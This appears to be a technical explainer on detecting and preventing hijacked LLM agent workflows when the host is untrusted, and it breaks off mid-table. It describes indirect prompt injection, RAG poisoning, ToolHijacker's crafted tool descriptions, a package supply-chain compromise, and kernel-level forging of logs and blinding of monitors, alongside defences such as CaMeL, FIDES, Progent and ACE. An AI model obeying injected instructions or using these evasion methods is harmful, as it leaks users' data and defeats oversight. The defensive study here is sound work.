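# Detecting and preventing hijacked LLM agent workflows when the host cannot be trusted

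## How an agent runs on a host and who can alter its records

An LLM agent consists of a large language model (LLM) and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop and executes the actions it specifies. These actions include opening files, running commands and sending email, and a single task can require a long sequence of them. Workflow hijacking is an unauthorised change to that sequence or to the input or output of any action in it. For example, a hijacked agent might send a confidential file to a stranger while its user sees a message that the task succeeded.

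To detect such a change, a defender needs a record of what the agent did. Most available records come from the computer the agent runs on, and an attacker with enough access to that computer can rewrite them. The access required differs from one record to the next.

### The agent loop

The runtime, which some developers call a harness, is the program that runs the loop. The host is the computer or virtual machine, including its operating system, on which the runtime and its tools run. A tool call is an action that the model requests and the runtime executes. A workflow is the ordered sequence of tool calls that carries out a task.

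The model usually sits on its provider's servers and only produces output for the runtime to act on. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page from the company that makes the Claude models. The loop it describes has five steps:

1. The runtime sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments.
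3. The runtime executes the tool.
4. The runtime sends the model a new request, containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason.

A few tools are exceptions. For instance, Anthropic runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, and the customer's runtime receives only the results.

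*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. After these calls, the agent sends the user a closing message, such as a note that it has added a file, but its main output is often the changes it made on the machine. The model writes the closing message from the results the runtime gave it, and the basic loop does not check that message against the disk.

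### One task as four tool calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document and email the summary to a colleague. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a task of this kind into the sequence OpenFile → Summarize → ComposeEmail → SendEmail. OpenFile reads the document from disk, Summarize condenses it, ComposeEmail assembles the recipient, subject and body, and SendEmail passes the message to a mail server. The paper describes a monitor that tries to recognise an agent's activity from a computer's radio emissions, and it calls each of these steps a "skill", meaning a type of tool call that lasts seconds.

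Real agents often do the middle two steps without tool calls. Anthropic lists summarisation among the jobs a model can do without any tool, whereas sending an email always needs one. An agent built on that advice would make two tool calls. Between them, the model would generate text on the provider's servers, and the host would have little to record. In the example used from here on, the runtime executes all four steps as tool calls.

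An attacker could add a second SendEmail with a different recipient, or keep the same sequence and change the address in the existing one.

### Processes, the kernel and virtual machines

A process is a running program with its own memory. Each process runs under a user account, whose rights determine which files the process may read or change. An agent that Alice starts from her own account ordinarily has all of her rights, and so do its tools. Root, the administrator account on Linux and similar systems, bypasses almost all permission checks.

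The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls hardware, processes and files. To read the disk or open a network connection, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks the account's rights before carrying out the request. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes this more generally as an operating system authorising requests from subjects (users and processes) to perform operations on objects (files and sockets, the endpoints of network connections). Root is separate from the kernel, but on many machines it can load code into the kernel, so an attacker who has root access can often gain control of the kernel too.

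A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own operating system and kernel. The hypervisor is the program that runs underneath and shares one physical machine among several virtual ones. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described this arrangement as "an operating system for running an operating system". A kernel inside a virtual machine controls everything in that machine but should have no way to change the hypervisor.

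### Six records of one email

For example, the runtime might handle the SendEmail call by starting a small mail program on the host, which connects to a company mail server on another machine. This one action can leave records in six places.

The model provider holds the first record. Its model produced the request for SendEmail, and the next message from the runtime contains the result. In the format Codex uses, which Bolin reproduces, one item contains the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier, and a second contains the same identifier and the tool's output. The runtime fills in the second item, so the provider has direct evidence of what the model requested but only the runtime's report of what happened on the host. The provider may also keep the record only briefly or not at all. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial users of Claude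 Code, its coding agent, and says some organisations can arrange for zero retention. Even with zero retention, Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if it flags the session for a policy violation.

The runtime's trace is the second record, and usually the easiest to read, because it describes the action in the same terms as the task. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a common format for agent traces, and a related attribute list includes fields for a tool call's arguments and identifier. Claude Code also writes a plain-text transcript to the user's home directory, including whatever passes through a tool. Anthropic warns that the operating system's file permissions are the transcript's only protection. Setting one environment variable stops the runtime from writing it.

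A third record may appear in the system log. Many mail programs write a line there with the time, the recipient and the server's response, but some write nothing, depending on the program and its settings.

The fourth comes from a probe in the kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built with eBPF, a facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel. Applied to SendEmail, such a monitor would record the system call `execve` when the mail program starts, `openat2` when it opens a file and `connect` when it contacts the server. The monitor can also trace the mail program back to the agent by following which process started which. But these events would look much the same whether the email carried the summary to the colleague or the whole document to somebody else. This gap between low-level events and the meaning of the action is called the semantic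 gap, and it affects every monitor that works below the runtime.

Network equipment can make a fifth record, of the address the host contacted, the time and the amount of data. The equipment cannot read messages sent over TLS, the standard encryption for internet traffic, which Anthropic uses for traffic to the model. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and all their outbound traffic goes through a proxy that keeps an audit log.

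The mail server makes the last of the six records, which contains the message as it arrived, the account that submitted it, the recipient and the time. This record is the best of the six for checking whether an email went to the wrong person. It is also better evidence than the copy in Alice's "Sent" folder, which anybody with her password can usually delete. It is of little use for working out why the email went there, since the entry could look the same if Alice had sent it by hand.

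### Four levels of attacker

Whether any of these records can serve as evidence depends on what the attacker controls. Four levels cover the cases that matter here:

- Level 1 controls only text that the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or the description of a tool.
- Level 2 runs code on the host with the agent's rights.
- Level 3 controls the host's kernel.
- Level 4 controls a layer beneath or outside the host's operating system, for example the hypervisor or the mail server.

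On the host, an attacker at level 2 or 3 has all the powers of the level before. At level 4, the attacker's powers depend on which system they control. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can rewrite the memory of the whole virtual machine, while one who controls only the mail server can falsify the mail records but can't alter anything on the host.

The table gives the usual position for the SendEmail example, with the network recorder and the mail server on separate machines.

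| Record | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider's copy | No | Cannot edit stored entries; can send false tool results | As level 2 | Yes, with control of the provider |
| Runtime's trace on the host | Can influence the model's text in it | Yes | Yes | Yes, with control of the hypervisor |
| System log on the host | No | Can often add false lines; usually cannot edit old ones | Yes | Yes, with control of the hypervisor |
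| Kernel probe | No | Usually not | Yes | Yes, with control of the hypervisor |
| Network record | No | Cannot edit it; can choose what traffic to send | As level 2 | Yes, with control of the recorder |
| Mail server's log | No | Cannot edit it; can send more email from the account | As level 2 | Yes, with control of the server |

Levels 1 and 2 are less distinct than they appear in the table. If the agent has a tool that runs shell commands, an attacker can put text on a web page telling it to run one. If the model complies, the command runs with Alice's rights, and a single command is enough to delete the transcript. The same attacker can do much less through an agent that can only open files and send email.

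Getting from level 2 to level 3 normally requires a further weakness, such as a kernel flaw or a badly configured administrator account. Gan and colleagues assume this step in their threat model. Their attacker first gains code execution through hidden instructions, a poisoned database or a compromised software component, then obtains root or kernel control, and from there intercepts system calls, bypasses eBPF monitors and forges or suppresses audit logs. They describe this escalation as routine, but the work they cite concerns bootloaders and processor side channels, and they give no figure for how often an attack on an agent gets that far. The assumption is sensible for a machine that handles payments, but probably too pessimistic for the average prompt injection.

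The attacker's capabilities at level 3, where they control the kernel, are much less open to dispute. A trust boundary encloses everything an attacker controls once they compromise one part of it. Here, the runtime's trace, the system log and the kernel probe's record are all inside the same boundary, so agreement among them adds little evidence that they are accurate. Copies that left the host before the attack remain outside the boundary.

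Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries at which AgentSight observes an agent "tamper-proof", while Gan and colleagues say an attacker can blind eBPF monitors. These claims are compatible because the two groups have different attackers in mind. In the AgentSight test, the attacker controlled text and never touched the kernel. A hidden prompt on a web page led a coding agent to send a password file to an outside server, and the probes captured the whole chain of events.

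### Three requirements for a monitor

The standard for judging a monitor is older than any of this software. Anderson was concerned with a user who has legitimate access to a shared computer and writes programs to get at other people's data. His report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It set three requirements:

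- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because otherwise an attacker can disable the check itself.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a system of the day, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system ran on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to analyse completely. The system was not tamperproof either, since several teams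 had already broken into it.

The same requirements can be applied to an agent's records if the monitor is judged on how well it records actions, not on whether it blocks them. A reference monitor decides whether an access may go ahead, while most agent monitors only record what happened, so one could record every action accurately and still let the email go. The runtime's trace fails the first two requirements. A level 2 attacker can edit it, and as Zheng and colleagues point out, a single shell command can leave a gap in it, because the trace contains the command but not necessarily what the programs it started went on to do. A kernel probe covers those programs too and is hard for a level 2 attacker to reach. However, it does badly on size, because although the probe itself may be tiny, its accuracy depends on the whole kernel, and Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code.

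Moving a monitor off the host can put it out of a level 3 attacker's reach, but this addresses only tampering. Anderson's concept also assumed, among other things, reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. A mail server's log depends on reliable identification because it records which account sent a message but does not show whether Alice, her agent or an intruder was using the account.

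## How an agent's workflow is hijacked

A hijacked workflow may contain a dozen unauthorised tool calls or differ from the intended one by a single email address. A monitor that compares only the names and order of the calls would detect the extra calls but not the changed address. Gan and colleagues list seven forms of hijacking. Attackers can cause them in several ways, such as placing text on a web page or malicious code in a software package.

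### Seven forms of hijacking

The table applies the seven forms to the example task, in which Alice's agent runs OpenFile → Summarize → ComposeEmail → SendEmail.

| Form | Example | Does the sequence of calls change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | The agent runs a second SendEmail, addressed to a stranger | Yes |
| Omission | The agent skips Summarize and emails the whole document | Yes |
| Substitution | The agent posts the summary on a public website instead of running SendEmail | Yes |
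| Reordering | ComposeEmail runs before Summarize, so the email contains the whole document | Yes, though the same four calls run |
| Branch injection | After OpenFile, the agent searches the disk for passwords and uploads them, then returns to the summary | Yes |
| Parameter manipulation | SendEmail runs with the attacker's address | No |
| Tool-result poisoning | Summarize returns a summary with a false bank account number | Not by itself |

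Gan and colleagues define hijacking as an unauthorised change to the intended sequence of skills. Taken literally, this definition excludes parameter manipulation and tool-result poisoning, although both are on their list of attacks.

The forms also overlap, because the model chooses each call partly based on earlier results, so a poisoned result can lead it to add or drop a later call. Substitution can be hard to detect if the malicious tool has the same name as the legitimate one, because a record of names alone would look normal.

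### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in 2023. According to the summary of their work in *RevPRAG* (2024), an attacker places a small amount of malicious text on a website, and an LLM system later retrieves it.

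An attacker can hijack the workflow through the tool results that the agent loop sends to the model. Suppose the attacker has added an instruction to the document that Alice wants summarised. OpenFile reads the document, and the runtime sends the text to the model along with Alice's request. Developers label the two differently and train models to ignore instructions in tool results, but this behaviour is learned, and the model sometimes follows them anyway. If it does, it requests a second SendEmail call, and a runtime with no further checks executes it like any other.

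This is a level 1 attack. The attacker has not broken into any software and may never find out whether the attempt worked.

### How often current models follow hidden instructions

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, was an early standard test of agent hijacking. It gives an agent 97 everyday tasks, such as handling email or making a bank payment, and hides instructions in the tools' results. It checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Researchers still use it to compare defences, but its original scores are for models that are now several generations old. In a comparison of companies' safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat listed AgentDojo as the only prompt injection test for Meta's Llama models and found no published prompt injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models.

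Newer tests are harder. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built partly because its latest models scored too high on the commonly used robustness tests for the results to be informative. Anthropic replaced an older benchmark for the same reason. According to TechFeed, it developed the new one with the security company Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, and the test contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks across coding, tool use and graphical interfaces.

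Independent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of results from late 2026. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. The news reports *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (iAfrica) and *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (Fakti.bg) give the tracker's injection results. The table also includes figures for older Claude models, some of them from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a VentureBeat article on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

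| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | TechFeed |
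| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | TechFeed |
| Gemini 4 Argon, tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, tracker | 15 | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, tracker | Not stated | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The rows come from different tests, so the safest comparisons are between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and among the models in the tracker. The best models have become much harder to hijack, but the choice of model still matters a great deal. iAfrica notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones. The setting matters too, as the two results for Opus 4.6 show. With extra safeguards, the 200-attempt figure for the graphical interface fell only to 57.1%.

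An attacker who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed. Against Opus 4.5, the measured chance of at least one success was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*n*, which is about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured figures are probably lower because some scenarios hold up however often the attacker tries, while others fail quickly. An attacker who can email every employee of a company gets many attempts, so the single-attempt rate understates the company's risk, although it may be about right for one document that Alice opens once.

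The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate for attacks could still be as high as about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the newer model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test included. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, which matters if an attacker can give the agent instructions from the user's own account.

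In OpenAI's tests, its models resisted instructions typed into the conversation (direct injection) better than instructions hidden in outside material (indirect injection). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, or roughly one failure in 10,000 versus one in 35. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.

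None of these rates is low enough to rule out hijacking in an agent that reads thousands of outside documents. The rates also depend on which attacks were tested. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. It also claims to be the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's rate of 2.5%.

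### Poisoned retrieval

Many agents search a database of documents and give the model the most relevant passages before it answers. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who can add text to the database can influence those answers if the search finds the added text and the model relies on it.

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), adding five malicious texts per target question to databases of millions of texts produced the attacker's chosen answer in 90% of cases. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one text per question and reported better results than earlier attacks. The 90% figure comes from models available in early 2024, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

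A wrong answer hijacks a workflow only when the agent uses it in a later call. For example, Alice's agent might look up her colleague's email address in a staff directory before it runs ComposeEmail. If an attacker has added a false entry, the agent runs the right four calls in the right order but sends the summary to the wrong person. Training a model to ignore hidden orders probably helps less here, because the false entry contains only an address, not an order.

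The attacker is at level 1 if they can add text by ordinary means, such as editing a shared wiki or filing a support ticket. If they break into the database server, they are at level 4 but control only that server.

### Tool descriptions

An agent's tools come with written descriptions, which the model uses to decide which tool to call. An agent with thousands of tools can't give the model every description, so a search step first picks the few that best match the request. The model then chooses among those.

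Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attacked both steps with ToolHijacker, described in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*. Their attacker publishes a tool on an open platform and writes its name and description. The attacker knows what kind of task to target, but cannot see the agent's model, its search program, its other tools or the exact wording of users' requests. The attacker therefore builds a practice version of the whole system and adjusts the description until the practice model reliably picks the malicious tool. One part of the description makes the search program return the tool, and the other gets the model to choose it.

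The attack works best with both parts. In one test on GPT-4o, the search part alone got the tool onto the shortlist every time, but the model chose it in only 5% of cases. The model chose it in 63% of cases with the persuasion part alone, and in 99% with both.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models with 700 requests for each of two tool collections, MetaTool (199 legitimate tools) and ToolBench (9,650). The version of the attack that needs no access to a model's internal calculations got GPT-4o to choose the malicious tool in 96.43% of MetaTool requests and 85.14% of ToolBench requests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 92.43% and 92.00%. Across both versions of the attack, the lowest success rate was 70%, against Claude 3 Haiku. Simpler handwritten injections succeeded against GPT-4o at most 32.14% of the time, mainly because the search step seldom found them.

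These rates are high, but all eight models are old by late-2026 standards. The experiment also covered only the choice of tool, and what the attacker can do next depends on where the tool runs. If it runs on the attacker's own server, the attacker receives whatever the agent passes to it and can return a false result, but has no code on Alice's computer and remains at level 1. If Alice has installed the tool as a program on her host, it runs with the agent's rights, and the attacker is at level 2.

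A malicious tool description can do harm even if the agent never calls that tool. *ToolTweak* (2025) cites work by Beurer-Kellner and Fischer on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They found that one tool's description could change how an agent used its other tools, and that an attacker could exploit this to read private messages and secrets. Shi and colleagues also cite research showing that the operator of a malicious MCP server can change a tool's description after the agent has approved it, so checking it only at installation is not enough.

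### Compromised packages

An attacker who gets malicious code into software that the agent depends on doesn't need to manipulate the model. The code runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, which usually puts the attacker at level 2 from the start.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. LiteLLM lets programs use models from many providers through one interface, and some agent frameworks install it automatically.

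Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how they think the attackers got in. LiteLLM's automated build system used a security scanner called Trivy without pinning it to an exact version, so a compromised copy ran during a routine scan. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing new releases. The attackers took these passwords and uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without changing its main source code.

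According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) adds that the code installed a backdoor that would let the attackers return later. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe, as were those running the official Docker image, a ready-made package with fixed dependencies.

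LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible. The report estimates that users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only about 68,000 downloads even if every installation had fetched a malicious version. The number of affected computers is unknown, since one machine can download a package many times.

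The malicious code stole credentials, and none of these accounts describes it changing an agent's tool calls. But LiteLLM often passes messages between the runtime and the model, so malicious code there could change the address in a SendEmail request before it reached the runtime. The model's original request would have been correct, and no injection benchmark would measure this risk.

### From hidden text to the kernel

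Hidden text can change what an agent tries to do, but the runtime can still execute calls only with the tools it has and the rights the operating system gives Alice's account. An injected instruction to read a file that Alice cannot open will fail, even if the model follows it.

To control the kernel, the attacker would first have to run their own code on the host. A shell tool would let them do this, but Alice's four-call agent doesn't have one, so they would need a flaw in one of its programs, such as the document reader. They would then need a further weakness to reach the kernel, such as a kernel flaw or an administrator's password left in a file that Alice can read. Running the agent as root would remove most of the barrier between the attacker's code and the kernel.

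Gan and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG and ToolHijacker as examples of hijacking. The PoisonedRAG experiment ended with a wrong answer and the ToolHijacker experiment with a wrong choice of tool, but neither reached the kernel.

Attackers can also use stolen credentials to gain a higher level of access. The LiteLLM attackers were looking for cloud keys, and a key with broad enough rights can let its holder replace or copy a virtual machine from outside. That is level 4 access, and the attacker would not need to compromise the kernel first.

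Many attackers don't need any of this. Alice's agent already has permission to read the document and send email, so a level 1 attacker can use those permissions to steal the summary. Controlling the kernel is more useful for hiding the theft afterwards. An attacker without that control may fool the model into telling Alice that all went well, but the kernel probe's record would still be accurate.

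## Stopping a hijack before the tool call runs

Even when hidden instructions fool the model, they have no effect outside the conversation until the runtime executes a tool call. Several defences therefore check the requested call before it runs. They compare it with limits that Alice or the agent's developer set before the agent read any untrusted text. These limits may be a plan, a list of permitted calls or a rule about where data may go. The check only has to detect a call that breaks the limits, so it can work without recognising the injection.

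### A plan written before the agent reads the document

CaMeL is a system from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models. The privileged model plans the task but never reads untrusted text, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Developers call this division the dual LLM pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together:

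1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a name or a summary.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
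5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

If Alice asks for a summary of `report.docx` and gives her colleague Bob's address, the plan might look like this:

```
doc     = open_file("report.docx")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", doc)
draft   = compose_email(summary)
send_email(to="bob@example.com", body=draft)
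```

Suppose the document contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to an attacker. The privileged model never reads the document, so it cannot add a second SendEmail call or change the address, which came from Alice. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it can only return a bad summary. Bob could therefore receive false information, which CaMeL does not aim to prevent.

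The task is harder to protect if Alice asks the agent to email "the reviewer named in the document". The plan then needs another line for the quarantined model to extract the reviewer's address. An attacker who edits the document can replace that address, and the dual LLM pattern alone would not stop this. CaMeL, however, tags the address as coming from the document, so a policy that accepts only trusted recipients blocks the email.

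CaMeL would also block the genuine address, which would have the same tag, unless Alice approved it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of such systems, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, that approval requests tire users and give attackers a person to deceive. "Out-of-band" means outside the model, though the checks may still run on the host. They also found that none of the systems specified well enough how data gets its first label. If a developer marks the company's staff directory as trusted, a false entry in it will pass every later check.

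According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and 2.7 times as many output tokens. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels, or indirect ways for information to leak. In one, an attacker triggers an error in the program.

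CaMeL checks each call when it is about to run, so it may discover a forbidden step only after doing most of the work. It also has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as "close every ticket you open". Nikolaou and colleagues add a stage that checks the complete plan before any tool runs. Their program converts the plan into a finite set of states and tests rules against every path through them. One of their rules is

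**AG**(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted),

where **AG** means "in every state on every path". In words, no path may send a direct message to an untrusted recipient. Other rules can require one call to come before another, which helps with omitted or reordered steps. The program simplifies loops to keep the number of states finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Labels that limit where data can go

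FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one call at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If one file has the readers {A, B, C} and another has {B, C, D}, text that combines them has the readers

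{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

FIDES enforces two main rules. A consequential call, such as SendEmail, may run only if trusted data led to it. A call that sends information out may run only if every recipient is permitted to read that information. Developers can adjust the rules for each tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

These rules would block Alice's harmless task in an ordinary agent, because OpenFile would put the document's text into the conversation and everything the model produced afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the document in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The main model calls a quarantined model to summarise the document, receives the name of a second variable that holds the summary, and passes that name to SendEmail, so the hidden instruction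 never reaches the main model. If the recipient's address also comes from the document, it is untrusted and FIDES blocks the call.

Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what the text says, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. An attacker could still make the answer wrong and so trigger a meeting that nobody requested. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests because few of the tasks needed it.

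On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and none succeeded against FIDES, after the researchers corrected cases the benchmark had misjudged. With the policy checks off, 21 succeeded against FIDES, because the main model could open a variable and act on what it read.

The loss in completed tasks was large. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent had the same policy checks. Compared with an agent without checks, and with no attack under way, FIDES did worse in all four of the benchmark's environments:

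| Environment | No checks | FIDES with checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The simple average falls from 84% to 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as modest. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names and making unnecessary calls. The travel score rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. But many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent, so better models will probably recover only part of the loss.

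### Permission rules for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the agent to the calls its task requires, using rules about tool names and arguments. For Alice's task, the rules could allow Summarize and ComposeEmail, OpenFile only on `report.docx`, and SendEmail only to Bob's address. The runtime blocks any call that no rule allows.

An LLM writes the first set of rules from Alice's request, before it reads anything untrusted. It may propose changes as the agent learns more, and by then hidden instructions could influence it. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, new rules *P′* take effect automatically only when

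*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*.

The new rules can take effect without approval only if they allow nothing that the old ones blocked. Approval can come from Alice or from a setting she chose beforehand. An injection therefore can't add the attacker's address without approval.

This protection depends on how narrow the first rules are. Progent does not track where a value came from. Suppose Alice asks the agent to email the reviewer named in a document, and the first rules allow SendEmail to any address. If the document is poisoned, the LLM might read it and then change the rule to allow SendEmail only to the attacker's address. The solver would accept this automatically, because the new rule allows fewer calls than the old one.

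Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o and an approver who accepted every request, to represent a careless user. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, while task completion stayed about the same on both. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and having a person review the rules and every expansion reduced it to zero. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones.

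Narisetty and colleagues found much greater drawbacks when they repeated the AgentDojo test using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. They used only eight user tasks from each of three environments. A weak model probably writes poor rules, which would explain much of the difference from GPT-4o.

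### Isolation between tools

The FIDES threat model classifies tool descriptions as trusted, even though the ToolHijacker attack worked through a tool's description. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its system first writes a plan from the user's request alone, without access to the list of tools the user has installed. The plan contains placeholders such as DocumentLoader and TextSummarizer.

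A second stage matches each placeholder with an installed tool. It evaluates each possible match separately, so a tool's description can't get a competing tool excluded. It also checks the plan for forbidden data flows, such as bank details going to an email tool cleared only for personal data. ACE then runs each tool in its own container, a restricted environment with its own permissions, and a central program passes all messages between the tools.

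Containers alone would not stop a hijack. Li and colleagues attacked an earlier system, IsolateGPT, which isolates each tool but lets one shared model read all the tools' outputs. In one attack, a malicious taxi app returned text that made the shared model report an inflated fare for a rival app. This attack fails against ACE because its planning models never read a tool's output.

ACE also prevented every attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases, as expected from its design. With its best combination of models, it completed 75.2% of the tasks. Many of the failures came from the matching stage, which found the right tool in 82.1% of cases. A malicious tool with a plausible description could still match TextSummarizer. It would then receive Alice's document and could return a false summary, although its container would limit what else it could do.

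A sandbox applies similar limits to the whole agent. The operating system or a virtual machine restricts which files the agent can open, which programs it can run and which network addresses it can contact. Alice's agent could work with access to only one folder and the company's mail server. This would stop an attacker from searching the rest of the disk or uploading files to other servers, even if they could run code with the agent's rights.

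A sandbox limits which resources an agent can use, but not what it uses them for. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email if the sandbox permits email. Sandboxing needs no extra model calls, but it can stop the agent from completing some tasks, depending on how strict the settings are. A single success rate for sandboxing would mean little, because a sandbox with unrestricted internet access and one limited to a single server offer very different protection.

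### Security and cost compared

The table summarises the test results for the four systems. The results come from different models and benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. For example, the CaMeL figures are for OpenAI's o3, while the FIDES figures are for GPT-4o.

| Defence | What it fixes in advance | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
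| CaMeL | The plan, and rules about the source and readers of each value | None within its threat model | 77%, against 84% undefended | About 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens |
| FIDES | Rules about trusted data and permitted readers | From 152 to 0 | 50%, against 84% undefended | More model calls and longer waits |
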